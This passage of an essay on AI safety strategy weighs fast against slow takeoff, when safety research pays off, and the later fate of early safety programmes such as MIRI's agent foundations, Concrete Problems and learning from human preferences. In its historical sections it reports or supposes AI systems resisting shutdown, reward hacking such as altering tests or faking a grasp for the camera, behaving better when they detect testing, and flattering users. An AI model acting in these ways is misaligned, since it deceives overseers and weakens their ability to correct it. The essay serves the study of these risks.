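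He also argues that a fast takeoff makes "nearcasts" more useful, because AI has less chance to transform the world before it becomes dangerous. Nearcasting, a term introduced on the blog Cold Takes, means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Where that assumption holds, present researchers are less nearsighted than they would be about a distant and slowly changing future.

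Davidson called his conclusions very tentative. The calculation ignores data and training environments, and it assumes that AI improves continuously and that companies deploy each system as soon as they develop it. The nearest thing to a current measurement is how much AI already speeds up its own development. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the speed-up in coding at about twofold, but the evidence behind that figure varies widely. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, and thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey inside the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of four times. Coding is also only one part of AI research, so none of these figures directly measures how long takeoff would be.

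### Aiming present work at a fast takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should put off most work on AI risk, but he makes an exception for a sudden takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said in 2019 that people will know more later and will have more resources if they save them. He compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. But if AI appears all at once, in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, he granted, people can only act beforehand. If the average wait were two centuries and AI arrived completely suddenly, the danger in any given year would be one in 200, which might be enough to justify starting immediately.

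Hanson thought such a sudden arrival unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small advances. The record speed of locomotives, for instance, has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. If AI progress is similar, researchers who are only halfway to their goal can be confident that they will not reach it in the next five years.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers should choose their projects on the assumption that takeoff will be fast. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period in which they understood the threat much better, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate change, and might bring in hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. Neither would happen in a fast takeoff, so extra research today is likely to make much more difference if takeoff is fast.

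Work aimed at a fast takeoff can be more valuable even if a fast takeoff is improbable. Suppose a fast takeoff has a one-in-ten chance, and a slow one would bring a hundred times as much total work. Under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, a unit of work now is worth a hundred times as much in the fast case. Weighting by probability gives 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the fast case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the slow case, so work aimed at a fast takeoff is about 11 times as valuable. Nearsightedness doesn't obviously change this ranking, since today's researchers may know about equally little about the techniques in both cases.

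The argument also assumes that extra research can help in a fast takeoff. If safety is impossible in a takeoff of a few weeks, work aimed at that case achieves nothing, however few people are doing it. In the comments on the essay, the reply to this objection was that it called for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust evidence about how difficult the problem is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, because the strategy can affect which kind of takeoff happens. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Such a system would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, and safety researchers had argued against building it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. People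 who already assume a fast takeoff would overlook this benefit.

### What a slow takeoff leaves for early researchers

Buck Shlegeris's *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) starts from the idea that if takeoff is slow, most safety research will happen later whether or not anybody decides to defer it. In a fast takeoff, Shlegeris argues, the risk that AI seizes control never looks much more obvious than it does already, so the people who worry about it now will do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe. Companies will study those problems to make their products work, with far more staff than the safety field has.

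Early researchers are in what Shlegeris calls a "weird collaboration across time" with later researchers who do not share their concerns. The later researchers will be numerous and will know the systems, but they may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Early researchers can add most by working out which parts of the problem the later ones will neglect. Their choice of project therefore depends on predicting what will be obvious to later researchers, and when.

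Shlegeris had changed his mind about several well-known proposals for this reason. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot errors. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), people use the current AI to help them train and evaluate the next. Shlegeris had thought the wider field would not come up with these ideas. He now expected any company to use simple versions of them, since it would be strange to have a capable AI and not use it to check the next one. His slogan for this, which he admitted was slightly exaggerated, was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal." He still considered the early work useful because it examined systematically where such methods reach their limits.

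Shlegeris's advice is compatible with the 2014 advice. A researcher can work on fast takeoff because nobody else will have time to, or on the neglected parts of slow takeoff because nobody else will think of them. Either way, she avoids the problems that many better-informed people will solve anyway, which are the ones where Ord's case for waiting is strongest.

The case for waiting depends on problems appearing in weaker systems first. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord judged that AI's help with AI research probably won't cause an explosive takeoff. But he warned that even a temporary acceleration could pack five years of progress into one and skip the small failures people would have learned from. It might also speed up programming more than safety research, which would leave people less prepared for any given level of AI.

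### Whether time during takeoff is worth more

Some people argue that developers should bring takeoff forward. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs this case from statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, without fully endorsing it. The argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems, regulators tend to respond to what they can see, and the public can get used to AI by living with it. It may therefore be worth giving up some time before takeoff to get more time during it.

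The exchange is supposed to work through the "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could use but don't yet. If they hold back for years while chips improve, the stock grows, and whoever finally uses it may advance suddenly. If they use computing power as it becomes available, progress starts earlier but has less room for a sudden jump. One reader of the piece guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten the later period by about three months. On that guess, the pause is a net loss if a later month is worth more than two present ones. Another reader put the ratio at ten for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. At that ratio, the pause gains the equivalent of six present months and loses the equivalent of 30.

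But the exchange rate is also a guess, and a reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the technology largely determines its speed. Byrnes, in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, doubts that anyone can predict which bottleneck developers will hit first. He expects computing power won't be a bottleneck, because he thinks the world already has more than enough for AGI once somebody knows how to build it. If so, hurrying now brings the danger closer without lengthening takeoff.

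Even if later months were very valuable, that would not be a reason to stop work in the meantime. Byrnes compares bringing the final period forward to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then start work. They would do better to spend those years on whatever they can already do and then carry on. Funders can save this year's money for takeoff, but researchers can't save their working hours, so the claim about later months is a better argument for holding back grants than for leaving researchers idle.

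*Slowing AI*, a series by Zach Stein-Perlman, lists what is likely to change in "crunch time", shortly before developers deploy the critical systems. More powerful models help with research, and researchers can see more clearly what the critical systems will look like, so they choose better problems. The field is also more crowded, which reduces what one person adds. Stein-Perlman thinks time near the end is generally more valuable, though this depends on the goal and the size of the difference is unclear. He also doubts that gaining time now usually means losing time later, because a policy that slows AI today mostly makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a leading company's head start, because a company that uses it up on one delay can't use it for a later one.

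Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the increase in value formally. In the model, safety improves at a moderate rate while researchers have only precursor systems to study. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, researchers can test the real thing, which brings a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress. Then the easy discoveries run out and the rate falls back to roughly what it was before AGI. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years at that point, and in several it is also best to hurry beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

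Bostrom chose these rates of progress as plausible, without measuring them. He also considers only the interests of people alive today, which favours speed because they may die while waiting. Most importantly, the windfall helps only if developers can pause to use it. Bostrom notes that testing is of little use unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. An eight-month takeoff with several companies racing may not leave time for a year of fast safety progress.

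### Work that more people cannot speed up

Advocates of waiting usually answer that enough people can still do a lot of research in a short period. Soares argues against this answer in a 2022 essay. In his toy model, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If developers bring it forward by two years, researchers can't finish the long pieces in time, even if the more advanced systems help them complete the other 900 person-years.

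Soares imagines an AI developer who says that there may be few calendar years left when AGI is close, but many more researcher-years, because the best minds will want to study a misaligned AI once they have one in front of them. Soares doubts this, and argues that the extra researchers would not be enough anyway. Fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the technical machinery and sees the problem differently. If AI safety needs three of those cycles, even a large and well-funded field will not complete them in five years. Byrnes adds that people can take years to accept even correct ideas, as they did with evolution and plate tectonics.

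Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered serial work in 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. They expected the quantity of later research to outweigh the benefits of working in sequence, and noted that a slower takeoff also allows more sequential steps. The disagreement is about the longest chain of steps, so the total amount of research hardly matters to it. Davidson's median takeoff of three years is long enough for a two-year chain, the upper end of Ord's business examples, but even his conservative takeoff of 16 years is too short for a 25-year chain. Soares's 25-year figure is an illustration, so it does not settle which chain length is closer to the truth.

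How much a late start hurts depends on the kind of work. Soares thinks that observing how present systems behave is easy to divide among many people, and so is much of the work of studying an artificial mind once it exists. General theory about minds and goals is the hardest to divide, because the next step may depend on somebody first finding the right concepts. It also relies least on knowing the technique, so it may therefore lose the most from a late start and gain the least from waiting. Observing dangerous systems has to wait, but a large workforce could do it well even if it started late.

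One reader objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical science, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when many people work on it, as in wartime. The response was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Others doubted that people can reason their way to a solution without experiments, or thought that practical know-how might be enough for AI of about human ability, even without a complete theory. If they are right, the long chain may not exist. Soares was pessimistic about the theoretical research he wanted more people to try, and did not want humanity to rely on it alone.

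### Planning without a date

Anyone who waits needs a way to tell when to stop. In March 2026 Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that no clear signal is likely to come. He thought the uncertainty in his forecast (a median of 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years) was very unlikely to go away until the events arrive, when it will be too late for anything except hasty reactions. He compared an official who carries on as usual because the date is uncertain to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

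A range this broad affects what people should work on as well as when. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects the companies, politicians and technologies to be much the same as in early 2026. If it comes in 2035, a great deal may have changed in those nine years. Different companies might lead, perhaps because a financial bubble had burst, and China might have overtaken the West in chips. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models or transformers. Ord concludes that people who take the later dates seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to the present and more open to ones that would not work today.

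Research that depends on the details of current models is therefore most useful if advanced AI arrives soon. If it arrives later, research that still applies after techniques change will be more useful, and much of that work has to begin years in advance. Ord's examples include founding a research field, doing foundational research and training students.

Ord also estimated how much such slow projects lose from the risk that AI arrives first. A book takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. But he also notes that safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later. This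 raises the value of direct work today, in some cases by more than a slow project loses from the risk of being late.

Hanson said in his interview that people should build a field only just before they need it, and that the time it takes to build should roughly match the time remaining. In 2019 he expected AI to take at least a century, so he thought it was far too early to start. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about a decade to grow and the median date is 2038, Hanson's rule supports starting now.

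### Which timelines give most leverage

Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines compares how much good people's efforts could do, which it calls leverage, if AI research and development became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is. People who already know the field and can do direct work against an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if the date is 2027. Funders with the same aim probably have the most if it is around 2035, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, probably have the most if it is 2045, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, and Forethought thinks that is more likely with more time.

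Better understanding is one of the main advantages of the later dates. They allow eight to eighteen more years than 2027 for progress in science, philosophy, mathematics and the design of institutions, perhaps with help from AI. According to the note, researchers have publicly analysed some important dangers in depth only in the last few years. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little without any sudden takeover. In another decade, researchers might discover more such dangers and have better ideas for dealing with them.

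Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower if it comes later. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. The opposing argument, attributed to Altman, is that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow, because there is less unused computing power and the few leading companies could still agree to hold back. If Forethought is right, researchers can make the most use of the information advantage when AI comes late, because they have more years before takeoff and more time during it. Researchers might have a long time to study the systems that matter even if AI comes early, if the opposing argument is right.

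Longer timelines have drawbacks. Forethought suggests that the current technique may be unusually safe, because models that learn from human text pick up a detailed understanding of human values, which models built with a later technique might lack. The safety community is also likely to have less influence over whoever is leading by then. And some work can't be put off even though its benefits come late. A strong AI safety community in China, for example, would be most valuable on long timelines but would probably take a long time to develop.

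The note's numbers are frail, by its own account. Two of its contributors each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Both rated it highest in the 2035 scenario, by about 30 to 50 per cent over 2027 and 55 to 90 per cent over 2045. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. But one contributor's ratings were three to five times as high as the other's throughout, and that contributor called several of the underlying numbers "illegible guesses". Both had expected the longest timelines to rate highest. Afterwards they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured the shortest, which would strengthen the case for direct work now and weaken the advice to funders.

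## What became of safety research begun before today's techniques

Between 2014 and 2017 several groups did the kind of direct research that Ord thought people should mostly put off. They worked before the transformer appeared or just as it did, and years before large language models became the leading approach. The later history of their work is a rough test of how much value early research loses when nobody yet knows the technique. Four programmes are useful to compare because the researchers behind them disagreed about how much anyone could know in advance.

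### A theory for machines of unknown design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried to do safety research that required no knowledge of the techniques AI would use. In its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accepted much of the case for waiting. They wrote that it is difficult or impossible to begin most of the work of making smarter-than-human systems safe without working designs for them. So they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it came in ten years or a hundred. They left out problems that other people were already working on or that researchers could safely hand to AI systems later.

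Four of their six topics concern reliable reasoning. The standard mathematical models of learning leave out the fact that an AI is part of the world it reasons about. An AI also needs a sound way to compare actions it could take but won't. It can't work out every consequence of what it knows, so it has to be uncertain even about logic. And if it builds a smarter successor, it must judge that successor without being able to predict its actions. The fifth topic is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown, and the sixth is how a machine could learn what people value.

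One of the agenda's toy problems shows why a problem might persist whatever technique is used. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0. It has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. The agent is indifferent only when shutdown is worth exactly 10, and the designers would have to keep the two values equal in every situation it meets. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in Oxford, had proposed a method along these lines called utility indifference, which Soares and Fallenstein considered only a partial solution. The difficulty arises for any agent, however it is built, that has a goal and enough foresight to see that being switched off would get in the way.

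By 2014, MIRI's researchers and associates had shown that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate without being exploitable in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. They later developed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be wrong. None of this mathematics plays a visible part in how companies train or test their models in 2026. The vocabulary has lasted better, and "alignment", in roughly the sense that Soares and Fallenstein gave it, is now the name of the field. Testers also check whether models resist being shut down.

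### MIRI's own verdicts

When Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that a research project had "largely failed", he meant one that MIRI started in 2017, not the work described above. The 2017 project looked for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks. MIRI was betting that people could build advanced AI in another way and make it easier to understand. After more than three years, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts on it. Soares could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he did say that the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline.

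Work on agent foundations continued for a few more years. Then, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the institute had become relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations team left that June. According to *MIRI updates*, a newsletter from the same period, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this kind of work could yield significant results in the time available.

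MIRI's stated reason was lack of time, and it did not say that language models had made the theory irrelevant. Its 2014 agenda was written as if smarter-than-human AI were probably decades away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for AGI was nine years. By MIRI's own account, then, 2014 was too late to begin rather than too early. After ten years, the programme had not produced a method that anyone could apply. That fits Soares's view that some theory requires a long chain of steps, which adding people cannot shorten. It also fits the possibility that the programme was never on a path to a usable result and that more time would not have helped.

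### Problems that may not depend on the technique

The best defence of agent foundations is that people need to understand a problem before they can trust a practical solution to it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which would follow every move and every reply to the end of the game and then work backwards. No computer can do this in full, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for intelligence in general. They admitted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that the danger in this case made it crucial for some of the theory to come first.

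Some of Soares and Fallenstein's questions fit language models better than they fitted anything that existed in 2014. In one example, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. An agent that uses ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, although the two are bound to choose alike. Soares and Fallenstein then ask what the agent should do if the other player makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. They did not need to know about transformers to raise this problem. Companies now run thousands of copies of one model at once, with a little randomness in each answer, so something close to this situation arises every day.

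In the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before the capability itself. The reader thought that the two have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The record since then supports part of each view, because a problem can be independent of the technique even when every usable solution depends on it. The shutdown problem did carry over to a technique that the people who posed it had not foreseen. But the solution they were looking for, a carefully built set of numerical values, has no obvious place in a language model, because developers shape its behaviour with examples and rewards rather than by writing such values into it.

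The theory may still be useful. One reader argued in the comments on the 2024 newsletter that this kind of research should be ready in case AI systems can soon help complete it. If so, early theorists were preparing good questions for later, more productive workers. That is closer to Ord's preparatory work than to the direct work they thought they were doing.

### The cleaning robot

MIRI also prepared for the possibility that advanced AI would grow out of machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight research areas for that case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published the same summer, made a similar assumption and reached far more people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful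 behaviour caused by poor design. Most of their examples use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which is a harmful side effect. It might find a way to collect its reward without cleaning, which is reward hacking. Its owners can't check everything it does, so it has to work out from limited feedback that it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

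The account of reward hacking goes into the most detail about causes. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, because the reward depends on its sensors rather than the state of the room. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure that tracks success stops doing so once somebody aims at it. A capable enough agent could also tamper with the computer that calculates the reward. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as systems became more complicated and had more loopholes. They listed about ten partial remedies, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, and setting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent willing to exploit them.

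In 2026, AI companies' safety reports routinely use the term "reward hacking". A typical example is a coding model that alters a test instead of fixing the program. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have measured how training makes models more inclined to satisfy whatever grades them. Evaluators also plant opportunities to cheat, much as the trip-wire proposal suggested, though they could easily have thought of this without it.

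Other parts of the list fit later systems less well. The first advanced systems the public used wrote text and had no body. Dangerous exploration mattered little while models learned mainly from existing documents, but it matters more now that they act on real computers. The list also has no separate entry for models that recognise when they are being tested and behave better during the test, which is now one of the main difficulties in testing.

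### Assuming that no new ideas are needed

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, gave the general argument for working on known methods in a November 2016 essay. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, essentially by scaling up existing learning methods. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. If it happened, he argued, researchers could already see most of what they would have to work with. They would learn which approach had won and many of the details by waiting, and having the actual system might make them several times more efficient. But waiting would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

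The essay puts an upper limit on the information advantage. Suppose that a safety method would have to be completely different for each possible version of some unknown detail, such as the architecture. An early researcher can still bet on the likeliest version. If the probability of that version is p, then

speed-up from knowing the detail in advance ≤ 1/p

If four architectures are equally likely, someone who knows the right one is at most four times as effective as someone who has to guess. If ignorance of the technique were the only cause of Ord's tenfold loss, no technique could have more than a one-in-ten chance of being the right one. In the calculation based on Cotton-Barratt's medians, saving effort for later was worthwhile only if later research was more than 3.3 times as productive. Knowing the technique can't raise productivity that much by itself unless the most likely technique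 has less than about a 30 per cent chance.

The limit applies only if the researcher has listed the right answer among the possibilities. Christiano could assume this because prosaic AGI, by definition, would not rely on a method nobody had thought of. It is harder to say whether anyone could have listed the right possibility much earlier. He guessed that somebody in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to the group of methods he had in mind.

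Christiano also answered the view, common at MIRI, that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe. He thought it very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, he wanted to know early, because people would then have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe, and AI researchers might need strong evidence to change course. So early research can be worth doing even if it fails, but only if the failure is informative. MIRI kept the details of its 2017 project mostly private, so outsiders learned little from its failure.

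Christiano's broad assumption has held up. The transformer appeared seven months after the essay, and the most capable models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. He was less accurate about the training method. He expected superhuman systems to come mainly from reinforcement learning, but language models learned first by predicting text, with reinforcement learning added afterwards. Most technical safety researchers now take the broad assumption for granted, studying current models and expecting later ones to resemble them.

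### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, the month the transformer paper came out, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They started from a difficulty that both MIRI and *Concrete Problems* had described: people often can't write down what they want as a formula. But people can often recognise it, so the researchers asked them to pick the better of two short video clips of an agent's behaviour.

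A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score, R, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is taken to be

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model. As its behaviour changed, people compared new clips and the reward model learned from those too. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Soares and Fallenstein had called for something similar in 2014, a learner that notices where its examples leave a person's wishes ambiguous and asks.

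The experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons matched or beat ordinary training on some games and fell well short on others. The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a movement for which nobody had written a reward. Training the robot to do it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

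The researchers also ran into reward hacking. A robot arm meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. When people stopped supplying new comparisons as training went on, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

None of these agents used language, but the method needed only outputs that people could compare and a training process that accepted a reward. In 2019 an OpenAI team applied it to the language model GPT-2. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model summarised articles mostly by copying whole sentences. The people judging liked the results, possibly because copied sentences were easy to check. A year later OpenAI's summaries were better than those people had written for the same texts, though the team found that pushing too hard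 for a high score made the summaries worse. Christiano was by then leading OpenAI's work on aligning language models (Filan, 2021). In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Companies still train their models on comparisons in 2026, although AI systems now make many of the judgements, and much of the rest of the training consists of rewarding answers that a computer can check. This method is more widely used than any other from early safety research, but its effect on safety is less clear. It made models more helpful and less offensive, and it also taught them to flatter, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It probably sped up the industry too, by making language models pleasant to use.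 Christiano, replying to that criticism in 2023, thought the acceleration had been small, because companies could have got much of the same benefit from simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers.

### A physicist who was early

AI offers only about a decade of such evidence, so MIRI also looked for older cases. In 2015 Katja Grace, then a MIRI researcher, studied two occasions when scientists tried to prevent a danger from a new technology.

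MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one, and that such bombs could matter in a conflict with Germany. But he didn't know the technique. He knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and the mechanisms he had in mind would not have worked. British physicists received his warnings coolly. At the end of 1938, after more failed experiments, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom.

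It isn't clear what Szilárd's patent was for. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how it was supposed to help, since patents usually make an invention more public. According to MIRI's summary, Szilárd may have wanted either to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the army's attention, but the patent did neither.

Szilárd's efforts achieved more once he knew about fission. He persuaded colleagues to hold back many sensitive results, and others began to keep secrets too. In the spring of 1939, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress his measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history by a US government office, self-censorship largely collapsed at that point. According to MIRI, the French paper led several powers to start nuclear programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the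 German project on average, though this may have made little difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

In the 1930s, before fission was discovered, Szilárd tried to get physicists to agree to secrecy. He failed because his colleagues did not believe in a danger whose mechanism nobody could show them. Someone who favours waiting can point out that his five years of effort before the discovery accomplished almost nothing. But an agreement made in advance would have been valuable, because once the technique was known he had only a few months before the secret was out, and a single refusal was enough to end the arrangement. Nearsightedness can defeat early preparation even when the person preparing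 is right, because other people doubt the danger. Ord (2022) warns against reading too much into the episode, and would treat the history of the bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

### A conference that was on time

The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, waited until they had the technique. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA associated with a common gut bacterium. After another scientist warned of the danger, Berg decided not to put the new molecule into living bacteria. A year later a much easier method let researchers combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules.

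Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examined whether the conference was a successful case of acting long before a danger arrives. She found that it was not early action, because the risks came from experiments that people were ready to do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. He knew of nobody who had foreseen the efficient methods, and Grace found no earlier research aimed at the problem. A large and fairly well organised response came together within about two years of the discovery.

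The conference achieved its immediate aims. Everyone observed the halt, including scientists who disagreed with it, and companies followed the rules voluntarily. The rules loosened as evidence accumulated, as intended, and by 2015 they placed few limits on such research. Grace counted better general laboratory safety among the conference's important consequences, since newcomers to the field had been handling microbes carelessly.

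Asilomar does not show that a late start is safe. The danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows how the rules would have performed against a real one. The bacteria that scientists weakened as a precaution were hardier than the scientists believed. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Halving the rate of escape would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilisation. The biologists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Their field was small, its most respected members led the effort, and one public body funded most of the work and could insist on the rules.

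### Problem statements, methods and people

The problem statements from the early AI safety programmes have lasted better than the rest of their work. Their descriptions of reward hacking, harmful side effects and resistance to shutdown also applied to later systems that the researchers had not had in mind. The same had happened to earlier work. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, whose "call to arms" Soares and Fallenstein cite, proposed that a planning program should obey rules about what it must not disturb. By 2016 machine learning had overtaken planners of that kind, and *Concrete Problems* raised the same problem for robots that learn.

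Methods have lasted much less often than problem statements. Of the many methods these programmes proposed, only preference learning is in everyday use on a large scale. It had a bigger effect than all the problem statements together, so a funder can learn very little from an average over methods. Preference learning differs from utility indifference in requiring few assumptions about how the machine works inside. Researchers who can't foresee which AI technique will be used can at least ask how much a method depends on its details.

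The researchers adapted to today's techniques more easily than their methods did. Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris both worked at MIRI around 2020. Hubinger went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Shlegeris to run Redwood Research, which tests ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Bourgon recalls that between about 2006 and 2012 MIRI concentrated on building communities concerned with such risks. This may have done more for the field than any of its theorems, which would fit Ord's advice to put growth before specialist research. But nobody can tell how much the early projects trained these people and how much they attracted people who would have done well anyway. Some of them also used their skills to build more powerful AI, including Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete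 Problems*, who now runs Anthropic.

### Why the record is weak evidence

Anyone judging this work in 2026 has the benefit of hindsight, and a vague warning such as "the robot will find a loophole" is easy to match to later events. *Concrete Problems* therefore deserves credit mainly where it was specific, as in its explanation of how a reward that depends on sensors goes wrong. The comparison with present systems may also be premature. If developers adopt another technique before AI becomes dangerous, preference learning could drop out of use, and theories about agents that plan coherently towards a goal might fit the new systems better than they fit language models.

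The four programmes are also among the best known of their time, which biases the sample. Histories of the field leave out most early projects that led nowhere, so the share of early work that lasted is certainly lower than this selection suggests. Some forgotten projects may also have influenced people who never cited them, which would bias the sample the other way. A fairer test of Ord's guess of one tenth would be to list the safety research of, say, 2015 and trace what became of each item, but nobody has done this.

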